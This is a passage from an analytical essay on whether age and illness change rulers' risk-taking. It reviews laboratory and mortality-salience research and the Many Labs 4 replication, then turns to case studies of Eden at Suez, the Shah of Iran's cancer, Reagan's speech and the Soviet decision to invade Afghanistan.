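Laboratory gambles give less consistent results than surveys. *Age differences in risky choice* (Mata, Josef and colleagues, 2011) combined 29 comparisons between adults aged about 18 to 35 and adults aged about 65 to 85, with 4,093 participants in total. The experimenter described the odds in some tasks, while participants had to learn them by playing in others. The table gives the average difference between the age groups in standard deviations.

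| Task | How players know the odds | Older adults, compared with younger |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sure amount or a gamble | Described | 0.03 less risk |
| Blackjack | Described | 0.07 less risk |
| Betting on which box hides a token | Described | 0.47 more risk |
| Drawing cards from four decks | Learned | 0.28 more risk |
| Investing in two stocks and a bond | Learned | 0.46 more risk |
| Pumping up a balloon | Learned | 0.38 less risk |

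Across all the tasks with described odds, the difference was almost exactly zero. The token, investment and balloon figures each come from only two studies.

The card and balloon tasks suggest why the direction of the age difference in risk-taking changes when people have to learn. In the card task, two of the four decks look attractive at first but lose money over time, and good players learn to avoid them. In the balloon task, every pump adds money but makes a burst more likely, and good players learn to pump more than seemed wise at the start. Older adults learned more slowly in both tasks, so they took too much risk with the cards and too little with the balloon.

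Decisions about war or a new technology are more like the learning tasks, because nobody can give a ruler the true odds. If slow learning carries over to these decisions, an old ruler would take longer to abandon his first approach after events had shown it to be wrong, but he would not be especially bold or timid.

A newer meta-analysis reached a different result for choices with stated odds. In *Aging and Financial Risk-Taking*, Ordali and Rapallini (2024) combined 95 results from 49 studies and found that older people were more averse to risk in both lotteries and surveys. Economics studies often cover all adult ages, so they converted those results to make them comparable with psychologists' comparisons of young and old groups. Their wider selection of studies may explain the different result. Among the survey studies, differences in mental ability and health explained a significant part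 of the variation. Some apparent effects of age may therefore be effects of decline, which happens at different ages in different people.

Researchers have also tested whether age matters more when people stand to lose. Young adults typically avoid gambles when they could win money and accept them when they could escape a loss. In *Aging and loss decision making*, older adults avoided the gamble in both situations, so the age groups differed only over losses. This would make an old leader in trouble less likely to gamble for resurrection. But in *Who Dares, Who Errs?*, older adults took more risk than younger ones, both when they could win money and when a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. They felt less negative emotion, which accounted for the difference. A 2015 meta-analysis by Best and Charness found older people more cautious about gains, and Mata and colleagues found no clear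 pattern for gains or losses. Because these results conflict, predictions about rulers should not depend on the distinction between gains and losses.

Part of the confusion comes from the tasks themselves. According to *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, people's results on behavioural tasks were much less stable over time than their self-reports. Bagaïni (2023), in *Measuring Risk Preference*, explains that experimenters design such tasks to show how a change in the situation affects behaviour. Tasks that do this well may not reliably reveal lasting differences between people.

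Self-descriptions could overstate the decline, if older people call themselves cautious because others expect it of them. Gregory Samanez-Larkin, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, blames stereotypes for the belief that risk-taking changes dramatically with age. However, Dohmen and colleagues found a similar decline when a representative group of Germans chose between lotteries for real money. Ageing most likely makes people somewhat more cautious on average, by an amount that many laboratory tasks are too crude to detect.

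### Reminders of death

Besides having a different general taste for risk, an old ruler may think about dying more often than a young one. In the 1980s, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory, which describes the effects of such thoughts and draws on Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). In this theory, knowing that they will die would terrify people if they had no defence against it. They defend themselves by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and by feeling that they are valued members of it. If this is right, a person who has just thought about death should hold those beliefs more firmly and be more hostile to anyone who threatens them.

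Psychologists call the state of having been reminded of one's own death mortality salience. The standard experiment produces it in four steps.

1. Participants write short answers to two questions, one about the feelings that the thought of their own death arouses and the other about what will happen to them physically when they die. A control group answers matching questions about something else, often dental pain or watching television.

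2. Everyone spends a few minutes on an unrelated task. The theory predicts the strongest effect once death has left people's conscious attention but is still near the surface.

3. Participants judge a person, a policy or an essay connected with their beliefs.

4. The researchers compare the two groups. Because chance decided who wrote about death, any difference larger than luck would produce should come from the writing task.

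The best-known political use of this method is *Deliver Us from Evil* (2004), by Mark Landau, Sheldon Solomon and colleagues. In the first experiment, American students wrote about death or another subject, then read a statement praising President George W. Bush's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and his actions in Iraq. Those who had written about death agreed with it more. In the second, death-related words came to mind more easily after participants were shown references to the attacks too briefly to notice them. In the third, reminders of the attacks raised support for Bush, as reminders of death did. In the last, held before the 2004 election, students who had thought about death became more favourable to Bush and to voting for him, and less favourable to his opponent, John Kerry.

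The researchers concluded that fear of death increases the appeal of charismatic leaders. But Bush was also the sitting president and the candidate more closely associated with military action, so the experiments cannot show which of these attracted people.

Pyszczynski and colleagues tested support for violence more directly in *Mortality Salience, Martyrdom, and Military Might* (2006). Thinking about death led Iranian students to prefer a fellow student who supported suicide attacks against the United States over one who opposed them. It also increased support for extreme military force among American students, but only among conservatives.

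All these participants were judging other people's policies. The results could help explain why a frightened public allows a ruler to take a dangerous step, but they do not show that his own fear of death would make him take it. The participants were also mostly about 20 years old. In *Age-Related Differences in Responses to Thoughts of One's Own Death* (2007), Molly Maxfield and colleagues found that writing about death made young adults, but not older ones, judge moral offences more harshly. Perhaps a writing task has little effect on people who have already lost many friends.

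### Many Labs 4

By 2010 the theory seemed to have overwhelming support. Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments on mortality salience in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.35, equivalent to a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations between the groups. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so such an average can be far too high.

*Many Labs 4*, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, is a much stricter test. It repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans thought about death or television and then rated the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical of it. In the original study, thinking about death increased the preference for the pro-American writer. Klein's team randomly assigned some laboratories to follow a procedure that experts in the theory had helped to write, while the others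 designed their own from published descriptions. The comparison was meant to show whether replications fail because outsiders miss an important detail.

The project could not answer that question because the effect did not appear under either procedure. After exclusions, the analysis included 1,550 participants from 17 laboratories. With about 775 people in each group, chance would typically move the estimate by only 0.05 standard deviations, so a true gap of 0.75 would have been unmistakable.

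In *A Word of Caution about Many Labs 4* (2020), Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied to an early version of the results. They pointed out that the plan had called for at least 40 participants in each group at each laboratory, but the analysis included laboratories with fewer. When they kept only the laboratories that met this standard and used the experts' procedure, they found the predicted effect. It was reasonable to hold the project to its own plan, but choosing a subset after the results are known makes a positive finding by chance more likely.

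Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the data under many rules for which participants and laboratories to include. Most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard deviations, so even the highest was about a quarter of the earlier average.

The theory could still be right despite this result. *Many Labs 4* tested only one experiment, and an essay criticizing the United States may have offended students more in 1994 than a generation later. But the Bush experiments used the same standard writing task, and a small effect would have been hard to detect with the number of students they had. Those experiments are too weak a basis for predicting what an ageing ruler or his public will do.

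### Wanting to be remembered

Thoughts of death might also make people more generous to those who come after them. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, Leigh Tost, Morela Hernandez and Richard Larrick tested this in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). Participants read either an article about a death or a neutral one, then decided how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize to give to a charity. Some heard that the charity helped people now, others that it helped people in the future. People normally give less when the benefit is far in the future. But among participants who had read about death, those who heard that the charity helped people in the future gave more than those who heard that it helped people now.

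In a second experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company and divided a resource between their own company and others, either today or in the future. A reminder of death again made them more generous to others in the future. The researchers argue that people who think about death want to have a lasting effect on others, and that giving to people alive now satisfies this wish less well. This task is closer than most to a ruler's position, because the participant controls something that later generations will need. But it relies on a reminder of death to change behaviour, so the failed replication in *Many Labs 4* is a reason to doubt this result too.

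Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber avoided that difficulty in *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015) by asking about legacy directly. In a first survey, people who cared more about leaving a legacy were also more willing to protect the environment. This could mean only that conscientious people do both, so the researchers ran an experiment with 312 American adults. Half wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Everyone could then give part of a $10 bonus they might receive to a charity that plants trees. The essay writers gave more than the others and reported stronger intentions to protect the environment.

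Neither experiment appears to have had a direct replication on the scale of *Many Labs 4*. The nearest large test is *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, which tried 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote a letter for a child they knew to read decades later, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This raised support for climate policies by 2.6 percentage points, more than any other exercise. But none of the exercises made participants do more of a tedious task that had real trees planted when they completed it.

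Thinking about future generations probably changes people's opinions a little, and it may change what they do when the cost is a few dollars. The evidence that it makes them accept a larger cost is poor.

### From volunteers to heads of state

Almost none of the participants in these studies had ever governed. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018) is an exception, in which Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave the same decision problems to elected politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Despite their political experience, the politicians were more likely than the citizens to persist with a failing policy they had already invested in, and the wording of a problem strongly affected the risks they accepted. This persistence also resembles the slow learning found in older adults, so an old politician might be prone to it because of both occupation and age.

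People who reach the top are probably bolder than average to begin with. Suppose a man of 45 is two standard deviations more willing to take risks than the average for his age, and his willingness falls by 0.6 standard deviations by 75, about what the German and Dutch surveys imply. He would still be bolder than 92 percent of 45-year-olds. His own change may also differ from the average decline. Bagaïni cites German research in which people's ranking by willingness to take risks was only moderately stable over ten years, and least stable among the young and the old.

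Advisers could make up for some of an old ruler's weaknesses. The older adults in the card task had to notice the bad decks on their own, while a president has officials whose job is to tell him when a policy is failing. This only helps if they are free to speak. In a personalist regime, an official who brings bad news may lose his position, so the ruler may learn even more slowly than a volunteer working alone. Advisers might also notice a decline caused by disease before the ruler does, or hide it from others.

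Writing about death for a few minutes is also very different from receiving a cancer diagnosis or surviving a plane crash, as Yasser Arafat did, and a ruler in his seventies has probably already thought about his death many times. The failure to replicate the writing task's effects is therefore weak evidence about how a serious illness would affect him.

The legacy experiments are limited in a different way, because what was good for a participant's legacy was also good for the future. Zaval and colleagues' participants could act on their wish to be remembered only by giving money to plant trees, and the energy executives could do so only by leaving more for others. The experiments did not test a choice like that of a head of state who seeks a legacy through conquest or an untried weapon, which puts at risk the people he hopes will remember him.

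## Ill rulers: Anthony Eden at Suez and the last Shah of Iran

The medical histories of rulers may be a better guide to the effects of serious illness than experiments with volunteers. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, was 59 and had recurrent fevers when he sent troops to seize the Suez Canal in 1956. Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, was 54 when French doctors found that he had cancer in 1974. Neither man was old, so their cases help separate the effects of illness from those of age.

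### How illness can change a decision

Illness can impair a leader's judgement directly. McDermott (2007) studied four American presidents and argues that illness changes attention, emotion and the sense of time in predictable ways. One of them, Woodrow Wilson, had a stroke in October 1919, while the Senate was deciding whether to approve the treaty that created the League of Nations. In UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Scholar Examines Presidential Illness and Decision Making*, McDermott explains that Wilson had agreed to compromises before the stroke and then suddenly changed his mind, so the treaty failed. But in their psychological biography of Wilson, Alexander and Juliette George found the same stubbornness when he was president of Princeton University. If the stroke made an old habit worse, historians would struggle to tell how much each contributed to his refusal to compromise.

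Treatment can also affect a leader. John F. Kennedy took steroids for Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail, and narcotics and amphetamines for back pain. McDermott thinks these drugs might have altered his behaviour when he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961.

A leader's advisers may have their own reasons to hide his condition. In *When Illness Strikes the Leader* (1993), the psychiatrist Jerrold Post and the political scientist Robert Robins describe how, in closed societies with no clear procedure for succession, an ailing leader needs his advisers to conceal his illness, and they need him in office to keep their own positions. Post and Robins call them a captive king and his captive court. Such a ruler can stay in office long after he becomes unable to do the work, as Leonid Brezhnev did in the Soviet Union.

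Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, explain why the secret matters so much to a dictator. His backers stay loyal because they expect future rewards, which he cannot provide once he is dead. Let *h* be the chance that he survives the coming period, and *g* the chance that a new ruler would keep a given backer. A backer who stays loyal keeps his place with probability

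*h* + (1 − *h*)*g*,

while one who helps a rival take power keeps it with probability *g*. Suppose the ruler needs 100 backers and can choose them from 1,000 people, so that *g* is 10 percent. If he is sure to live, loyalty raises a backer's chance of keeping his place from 10 to 100 percent. If he has an even chance of dying, loyalty raises it only to 55 percent, so the advantage of staying loyal has halved. Illness weakens loyalty in a democracy too, but a democratic leader's supporters have less to lose, because most of what they get from the government goes to everyone.

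The researchers tested this with data on leaders' causes of death. They separated chronic conditions such as cancer, which people around a leader would probably notice, from sudden ones such as infections. Leaders close to death were much more likely to lose power, especially in autocracies. But losing power can itself shorten a leader's life, through stress or poor medical care in exile, so the date of death is an imperfect measure of how ill a leader was in office.

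Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that economic growth improved under sick leaders, which they interpret as the leaders' effort to hold on to power for the time they had left. This conflicts with Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's finding that growth falls as a dictator's time horizon shortens. A sick ruler may neglect the economy or try harder to improve it.

Finally, a ruler who expects to die soon may hurry to complete his plans. This is the most relevant possibility for risky technology, and the Shah is the best-known example.

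Books about ill leaders often focus on cases in which a sick man made a famous mistake. A fair test of the effect of illness would also include sick leaders who decided well and healthy ones who made the same mistakes. Afkhami (2003), in *The Sick Men of Persia*, calls Post's book a good introduction but says it lacks medical depth and close study of the documents.

### Signs of decline in Ronald Reagan's speech

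Researchers can sometimes look for a leader's decline without relying on the memories of friends and enemies. Ronald Reagan left the White House in January 1989, aged 77, and announced in 1994 that he had Alzheimer's disease. Visar Berisha and colleagues (2015) searched the transcripts of his 46 formal press conferences for early signs of the disease. Language Log's *Early Alzheimer's signs in Reagan's speech* describes their method.

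1. They removed Reagan's prepared statements, the reporters' questions and the transcribers' notes, leaving only his answers.

2. They counted features that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's disease. These were the number of different words he used, fillers such as "well", and vague nouns such as "thing".

3. They tested whether each count rose or fell over his presidency.

4. They repeated the analysis for his successor, George H. W. Bush, who had no known diagnosis of the disease.

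Over time, Reagan used fewer different words and more fillers and vague nouns. Bush's speech showed no such trend, but he is a weak comparison because he was younger when he left office than Reagan was when he entered it. Bush also held about twice as many press conferences in half the time, so a few unusual ones would have affected Reagan's results more. A *New York Times* report reposted by LabRoots (2015) mentions two other possible causes: a deliberate choice to speak more simply and the 1981 shooting that put Reagan in surgery.

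The change in Reagan's vocabulary may have come from the reporters' questions. Beckmann (2024) noticed that reporters asked more follow-up questions as the presidency went on, and a person answering a second question on the same subject naturally repeats words from his first answer. When Beckmann held the number and type of questions constant, Reagan's rate of different words stayed the same for all eight years.

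Beckmann's result does not explain the fillers and vague nouns. *Declines in Connected Language Are Associated with Very Early Mild Cognitive Impairment*, which followed a much larger group, found that speech fluency declined faster in those with early impairment. So Reagan's fillers could have been a real sign of illness, but they do not show whether his judgement was failing or whether decline affected a decision such as his 1983 proposal for a missile shield.

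The political scientist Robert Gilbert looked at Reagan's known medical emergencies instead. According to a 1993 Publishers Weekly review of his book *The Mortal Presidency*, Gilbert argued that the shooting and Reagan's 1985 cancer surgery probably contributed to the Iran–Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. If Gilbert is right, the danger came partly from what subordinates did while the president was paying less attention.

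### Eden and the Suez Canal

Eden's illness began in April 1953, when a surgeon removing his gallbladder damaged his bile duct. Two further operations could not fully repair it, and he remained prone to infections that caused sudden high fevers. *Late Deceiver*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that the injury nearly kept him from succeeding Winston Churchill, but he recovered enough to become prime minister in April 1955.

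On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government was its largest shareholder, and much of Western Europe's oil passed through the canal.

| Date | Eden's health | Decisions about Suez |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 1956 | Working normally | Eden tells President Eisenhower that Britain must be ready to use force as a last resort |
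| August | Pain and poor sleep on some nights | Britain and France plan an invasion; Eden rejects a suggestion to involve Israel |
| 5–8 October | In hospital with a fever of about 41°C | The United Nations debates the canal |
| 14–16 October | Back at work | French envoys propose that Israel attack first; Eden meets the French leaders in Paris |
| 24 October | At work | Britain, France and Israel sign a secret agreement |
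| 31 October–6 November | At work, increasingly exhausted | Britain and France bomb Egypt and land troops, then accept a ceasefire |
| 23 November | Flies to Jamaica to rest | British troops are still in Egypt |
| 9 January 1957 | Resigns on medical advice | The last British troops have already left |

Under the secret agreement, Israel would invade Egypt, and Britain and France would then send troops as if to separate the two sides. The plan failed within days, largely because the United States refused to support the pound while the fighting continued.

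David Owen, a doctor who later became foreign secretary, argues that illness and medication seriously impaired Eden's judgement. The timing fits, because Eden had rejected the idea of involving Israel in August but took up the French plan about a week after leaving hospital. *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* (Morris, 2006) reports that papers from the family's archives show doctors had prescribed him drinamyl, a mixture of an amphetamine, which is a stimulant, and a barbiturate, which is a sedative. According to BBC News, Eden's diaries suggest that he consulted doctors at least ten times between the nationalization and the end of October.

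Eden's colleagues disagreed about how much this mattered. Robert Carr, his former private secretary, found it hard to believe that Eden's health had no decisive influence "at least on the conduct of his policy". Sir Peter Tapsell, Eden's personal assistant in the 1955 election, thought it too simple to say that illness had affected his judgement.

The best evidence against Owen is that healthy men made the same choice. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, was 50 and his defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, was 42. They wanted to defeat Nasser because he was helping the rebels in Algeria, and their government brought Eden the plan to use Israel. In August the British chancellor, Harold Macmillan, who was older than Eden, had suggested using Israel. Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis* describes the tough line he took with an American envoy early in the crisis.

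Eden could not have gone ahead alone. *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* concludes that many senior ministers took part in the secret dealings and that Conservative members of Parliament would have supported the government however it had reached its decision. As early as January 1958, a writer in The Spectator (1958) called it "unfair and ridiculous" to blame the whole affair on Eden's illness, since his ministers were collectively responsible. Lexden (2016), a Conservative historian, goes further and argues that Eden had little choice but to act.

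Eisenhower was 66, had suffered a heart attack in 1955 and had undergone abdominal surgery in June 1956, yet he opposed the invasion. The crisis therefore contradicts a simple rule that sick leaders gamble. But *The impact of presidential illness on the administration of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (2012) lists the war among the consequences of his illness, so a sick leader may contribute to a war that he does not want.

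Carr's distinction between a policy and its conduct applies to Eden. Illness cannot easily explain why he was willing to use force, because he had decided on it the day after the nationalization and his colleagues agreed. It might help explain why an experienced former foreign secretary thought he could hide the agreement from Eisenhower. But he had other reasons to change his mind about Israel. By mid-October the United Nations had given him no excuse to invade, and he could not keep an invasion force waiting indefinitely.

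Eden was no more honest after his rest in Jamaica. On 20 December, he told the House of Commons he had not known in advance that Israel would attack. He was still defending his decision 20 years later. Hennessy (1996) quotes the journalist Henry Brandon, who met Eden in 1976 and thought Eden blamed the failure on a lack of American co-operation. Eden had an interest in that explanation, but it is also evidence that he did not see Suez as a sick man's mistake.

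There is also little sign that Eden was hurrying because he expected to die, and he lived until 1977. His case therefore bears on whether illness impaired his judgement, and it supports only a limited effect.

### What the Shah knew about his cancer

The Shah had far more personal control than Eden. Iran's parliament and cabinet could not stop him, and by the mid-1970s he made most large decisions on defence, oil and development himself. So if a fatal illness speeds up a ruler's plans, the effect should be easier to find in Iran than in Britain.

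On 9 April 1974, while staying on the Persian Gulf island of Kish, the Shah noticed a swelling under his left ribs, which turned out to be an enlarged spleen. *The death of an emperor* (Khoshnood and Khoshnood, 2015) reconstructs what followed, mainly from the diary of his court minister, Asadollah Alam, and the letters of Georges Flandrin, one of the French doctors who treated him. Flandrin and his teacher Jean Bernard arrived in May and diagnosed chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. The Shah's personal physician asked them not to tell him, so they told him he had Waldenström's disease, a related, slow-growing cancer whose name does not include the word "cancer".

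According to Flandrin, only seven people knew of the illness at first, including the Shah. Flandrin travelled to Iran 35 times without telling his own wife why. The doctors examined the Shah in his palace and put his chemotherapy pills in containers for an anti-malaria drug. His valet, unaware of the switch, ordered more of the anti-malaria drug, and the Shah took that instead of his chemotherapy. In February 1976 the doctors found his spleen enlarged again. Once he was back on the right pills, his blood count returned to normal within about five months.

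Most accounts agree that even the Shah's wife, Empress Farah, learned of the cancer only in the spring of 1977, from the French doctors. Hektoen International says she asked for the diagnosis to be kept secret, which she could not have done if the other accounts are right about when she learned of it.

It is harder to establish what the Shah himself understood. According to Middle East Quarterly, he accepted the diagnosis of Waldenström's disease but learned the full extent of his illness only several years later. In July 1977, according to Alam's diary, the Shah asked whether malaria had caused the swelling. One of his Iranian doctors believed he did not know he had cancer until 1978. When the French doctors prepared to tell him, Flandrin thought he had already guessed. The Shah asked them only to keep him well for two more years, so that Crown Prince Reza could finish his studies in the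 United States and spend a year in Tehran.

Other evidence suggests that he worried about his health much earlier. Empress Farah recalled that he gave a political testament to his prime minister and military commanders in October 1973, having just learned that he had Waldenström's disease. This is hard to reconcile with the French doctors' dates, though Time's *But his cancer could be cured* also put his first symptoms in about 1973. In 1975 he told the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, that he would not be in power much longer. Even if nobody had used the word "cancer", he probably knew from 1974 that he might not live to old age, and that would have been enough to make him hurry.

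The Shah also had to worry about the succession, since his son Reza was 13 when the doctors first came. He had named his wife as regent in the 1960s, long before he was ill, but after April 1974 he involved her and Reza more in affairs of state.

### Did the illness speed up Iran's development?

Post argued that the Shah, knowing he was dying, imposed his own timetable on the country. The strongest evidence concerns the island of Kish. After feeling his swollen spleen, the Shah told Alam that work there must speed up so that it would be finished in his lifetime. Few rulers have linked their health to a project so explicitly. But Kish was a resort, and its failure would not have endangered the country.

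The national programme was a much larger gamble. In August 1974 the Shah's government nearly doubled planned spending under its five-year development plan, although some of its own economists warned that Iran did not have enough ports, skilled workers or electricity to absorb the money. Prices rose quickly, and peasants moved to cities that could not house them. The government then cut spending, which put many of these migrants out of work shortly before the revolution.

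Oil revenue explains most of this without reference to the Shah's health. Between October 1973 and January 1974 the exporting countries roughly quadrupled the price of oil, so he suddenly had the money for projects he had wanted for years. Other governments did much the same. Venezuela's new president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, was 51 and healthy when he began a huge industrial programme in 1974, and Saudi Arabia's next five-year plan was many times larger than the one before.

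The nuclear plan fits Post's argument even less well. In March 1974, the month before the swelling on Kish, the Shah announced that Iran would build about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, or about 20 large reactors, over roughly two decades. If his symptoms had begun in 1973, illness could still have influenced him. But the oil price had risen by the time of the announcement, and he argued that oil was too valuable to burn for electricity. A 20-year programme also makes more sense as a gift to his son, or as a legacy, than as the choice of a man who cared only about what he would live to see. None of the reactors was working when he was overthrown, and the first did not supply electricity until 2011.

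A ruler's fatal illness may not explain a decision made shortly before his death, as France's nuclear programme shows. Officials and the state electricity company had prepared a crash programme of reactors, and the oil crisis had made it urgent. The government announced it on 6 March 1974, four weeks before President Georges Pompidou died of Waldenström's disease, and his healthy 48-year-old successor continued it.

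The Shah had also been in a hurry when he was young and well. Time's *The Emperor Who Died an Exile* reports that he told his ministers in the early 1960s, "I am going to go faster than the left". In 1963 he began the White Revolution, a programme of land reform, literacy and votes for women. His military build-up also came before the diagnosis. The New York Review of Books recounts that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger agreed in 1972 to sell him almost any American weapons he wanted. Illness may have made him less willing to slow down in August 1974, but the evidence does not support the claim that the country's timetable resulted from his illness.

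As the Shah's illness progressed, he became less decisive. During the mass protests of 1978 he refused to order the army to crush the demonstrators, and he left Iran in January 1979. Afkhami mentions that the Shah's doctors had given him steroids, which can cause both mania and depression. But a reluctance to kill his subjects, or to leave his son a throne that depended on the army, would explain the same behaviour.

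Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the Shah as an example of a ruler whose supporters stopped defending him because he was ill. This is hard to reconcile with the secrecy around his illness, because the generals could not act on something they did not know about. *The New York Times* reported rumours of it in September 1975, so some supporters may have suspected. Even so, the army declared itself neutral only in February 1979, almost four weeks after he had left Iran. By then, his departure was a better reason to abandon him than his health.

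The secret may have done more damage abroad. McDermott (2010), in *Foreign Leadership and Medical Intelligence*, argues that the American government did not know how ill the Shah was, and that this ignorance began a chain of events leading to the hostage crisis. In October 1979 President Carter let him enter the United States for treatment. Many Iranians suspected a plot to restore him, and militants seized the American embassy in Tehran two weeks later. Khoshnood and Khoshnood doubt that Western intelligence agencies were so poorly informed. They cite a former CIA official who believed that French intelligence had known about the cancer as early as 1972, before any of the symptoms in Alam's diary. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear what Carter's officials could have known in time to change their policy.

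### How foreign officials judge an ageing leader

Governments without reliable medical information often rely on what their officials notice in meetings. Byun and Carson found that such impressions influenced how Washington dealt with three elderly Asian leaders. They explain these impressions with research on ageing. People hold stereotypes about the old, and a few signs of confusion can bring them to mind.

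Three leaders are too few to show how often this happens. The American officials had other reasons for their choices, since Syngman Rhee's South Korea was an ally that depended on American protection and Mao Zedong's China was a rival that Washington wanted to win over. Still, the study identifies a danger that statistics on leaders' ages would not show. A ruler who fears that foreigners think him senile might take a risk to prove them wrong, and a rival who wrongly believes the ruler is senile might provoke him.

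### Removing a leader who can no longer govern

Eisenhower's illnesses started a campaign for clearer rules on presidential incapacity, which led to the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution in 1967. A president who expects to be incapacitated, for example during surgery, can hand his powers to the vice-president and take them back afterwards. If he cannot or will not do so, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to serve, and the vice-president takes over at once. If the president objects and they insist, he resumes his powers unless two-thirds of both houses of Congress vote to stop him. The amendment does not define incapacity or require a medical examination. The people who must act first also owe their positions to him, and they did not use the procedure even on the day Reagan was shot. Owen has proposed an independent medical assessment before a leader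 takes office. A review of his book *In Sickness and in Power* welcomes the idea but questions whether anyone could guarantee the doctors' independence.

A personalist regime may have similar rules, but no court or legislature is independent enough to apply them against the ruler. An official who calls him unfit is in effect attempting a coup. In November 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had seven doctors certify that the 84-year-old president, Habib Bourguiba, could no longer carry out his duties. Ben Ali then took the presidency, as the constitution allowed, and held it for 23 years.

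## The aged Soviet Politburo and the invasion of Afghanistan, 1979

Leonid Brezhnev's colleagues could have replaced him, as they had his predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964, but they kept him as general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party through years of failing health. In December 1979 Brezhnev and a few other elderly men sent an army into Afghanistan. The war lasted nine years and killed almost 15,000 Soviet soldiers and far more Afghans.

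The same men on the Politburo, the party committee that ruled the Soviet Union, had considered sending troops to Afghanistan nine months earlier and refused. Enough of the committee's records are now public to compare the two decisions.

| | Age on 12 December 1979 | Post | March 1979 | December 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonid Brezhnev | 72 | General secretary | Refused to send troops | Approved the invasion |
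| Yuri Andropov | 65 | Head of the KGB | Opposed troops after the first day | Proposed removing the Afghan leader |
| Dmitri Ustinov | 71 | Defence minister | Prepared plans, then opposed troops | Pressed for a large force |
| Andrei Gromyko | 70 | Foreign minister | Opposed troops after the first day | Supported the invasion |
| Mikhail Suslov | 77 | Party ideologist | No recorded part in the debate | Supported the invasion |
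| Konstantin Chernenko | 68 | Party secretary | Opposed troops | Wrote out the resolution |
| Alexei Kosygin | 75 | Prime minister | Argued against troops | Opposed the invasion, but was absent |
| Nikolai Ogarkov | 62 | Chief of the General Staff, not in the Politburo | No recorded view | Opposed the invasion |

Brezhnev was in poor health by then. Yevgeny Chazov, the Kremlin's chief doctor, later wrote that Brezhnev's capacity for critical thought had declined. Former aides said he worked only a few hours a day. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became a non-voting member of the Politburo in November 1979, recalled that some of its meetings in Brezhnev's last years lasted 15 or 20 minutes because longer ones tired him. These men had reason to blame a dead leader, but their accounts agree.

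### The refusal in March

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978 under Nur Muhammad Taraki and his deputy, Hafizullah Amin. In March 1979 much of the army garrison in Herat joined a revolt, and Taraki asked Moscow for troops. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* covers the three days of debate that followed.

On 17 March most speakers leaned towards sending troops if the Afghan army could not cope. Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not lose Afghanistan under any circumstances. Ustinov presented two military plans, one of which would send an airborne division into the country in a single day. Kosygin wanted to try political measures first and asked whom the soldiers would be fighting. Andrei Kirilenko, a 72-year-old party secretary, chaired the meeting because Brezhnev was ill, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Afghanistan*.

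Kosygin then telephoned Taraki, who wanted Soviet soldiers from Tajikistan to wear Afghan uniforms and drive tanks. When Kosygin asked why he could not raise troops in Kabul, Taraki let slip that almost nobody there supported his government.

The mood had changed by the next day. Andropov said that only Soviet bayonets could put down the revolt, and that using them was "entirely inadmissible". Gromyko agreed, saying an invasion would wreck détente (the easing of tension with the West), the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons and Brezhnev's planned meeting with President Carter. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Exerpt from Politburo Meeting on Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* records Chernenko's warning that the world would accuse them of aggression. Brezhnev joined the discussion on 19 March and endorsed the refusal to send troops, complaining that the Afghan army was falling apart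 "and we are supposed to wage the war for them". He gave Taraki the answer in person on 20 March.

The five men who spoke most in March had an average age of 70, but they gave up their first approach overnight when they received new information, unlike the older volunteers in the laboratory card games, who were slow to change theirs. On 1 April Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Boris Ponomarev, head of the party's international department, wrote a report arguing against sending troops. They predicted damage to disarmament and a wider rebellion, and both followed the invasion.

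### The murder of Taraki

In September Taraki stopped in Moscow, where Brezhnev embraced him and promised him support. Within days Amin overthrew Taraki, and on 8 October Amin's men smothered him in his bed.

Brezhnev took the murder personally. Lyakhovskiy (2007), in *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul*, quotes Chazov's recollection that Brezhnev called Amin "scum" and asked whether other countries could still believe his word if his promises of protection meant nothing. Lyakhovskiy, a Russian general and historian who had served in Afghanistan, considers this reaction the key to the decision and ranks "the personal factor" above any objective need for troops. Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, also treats the murder as the turning point.

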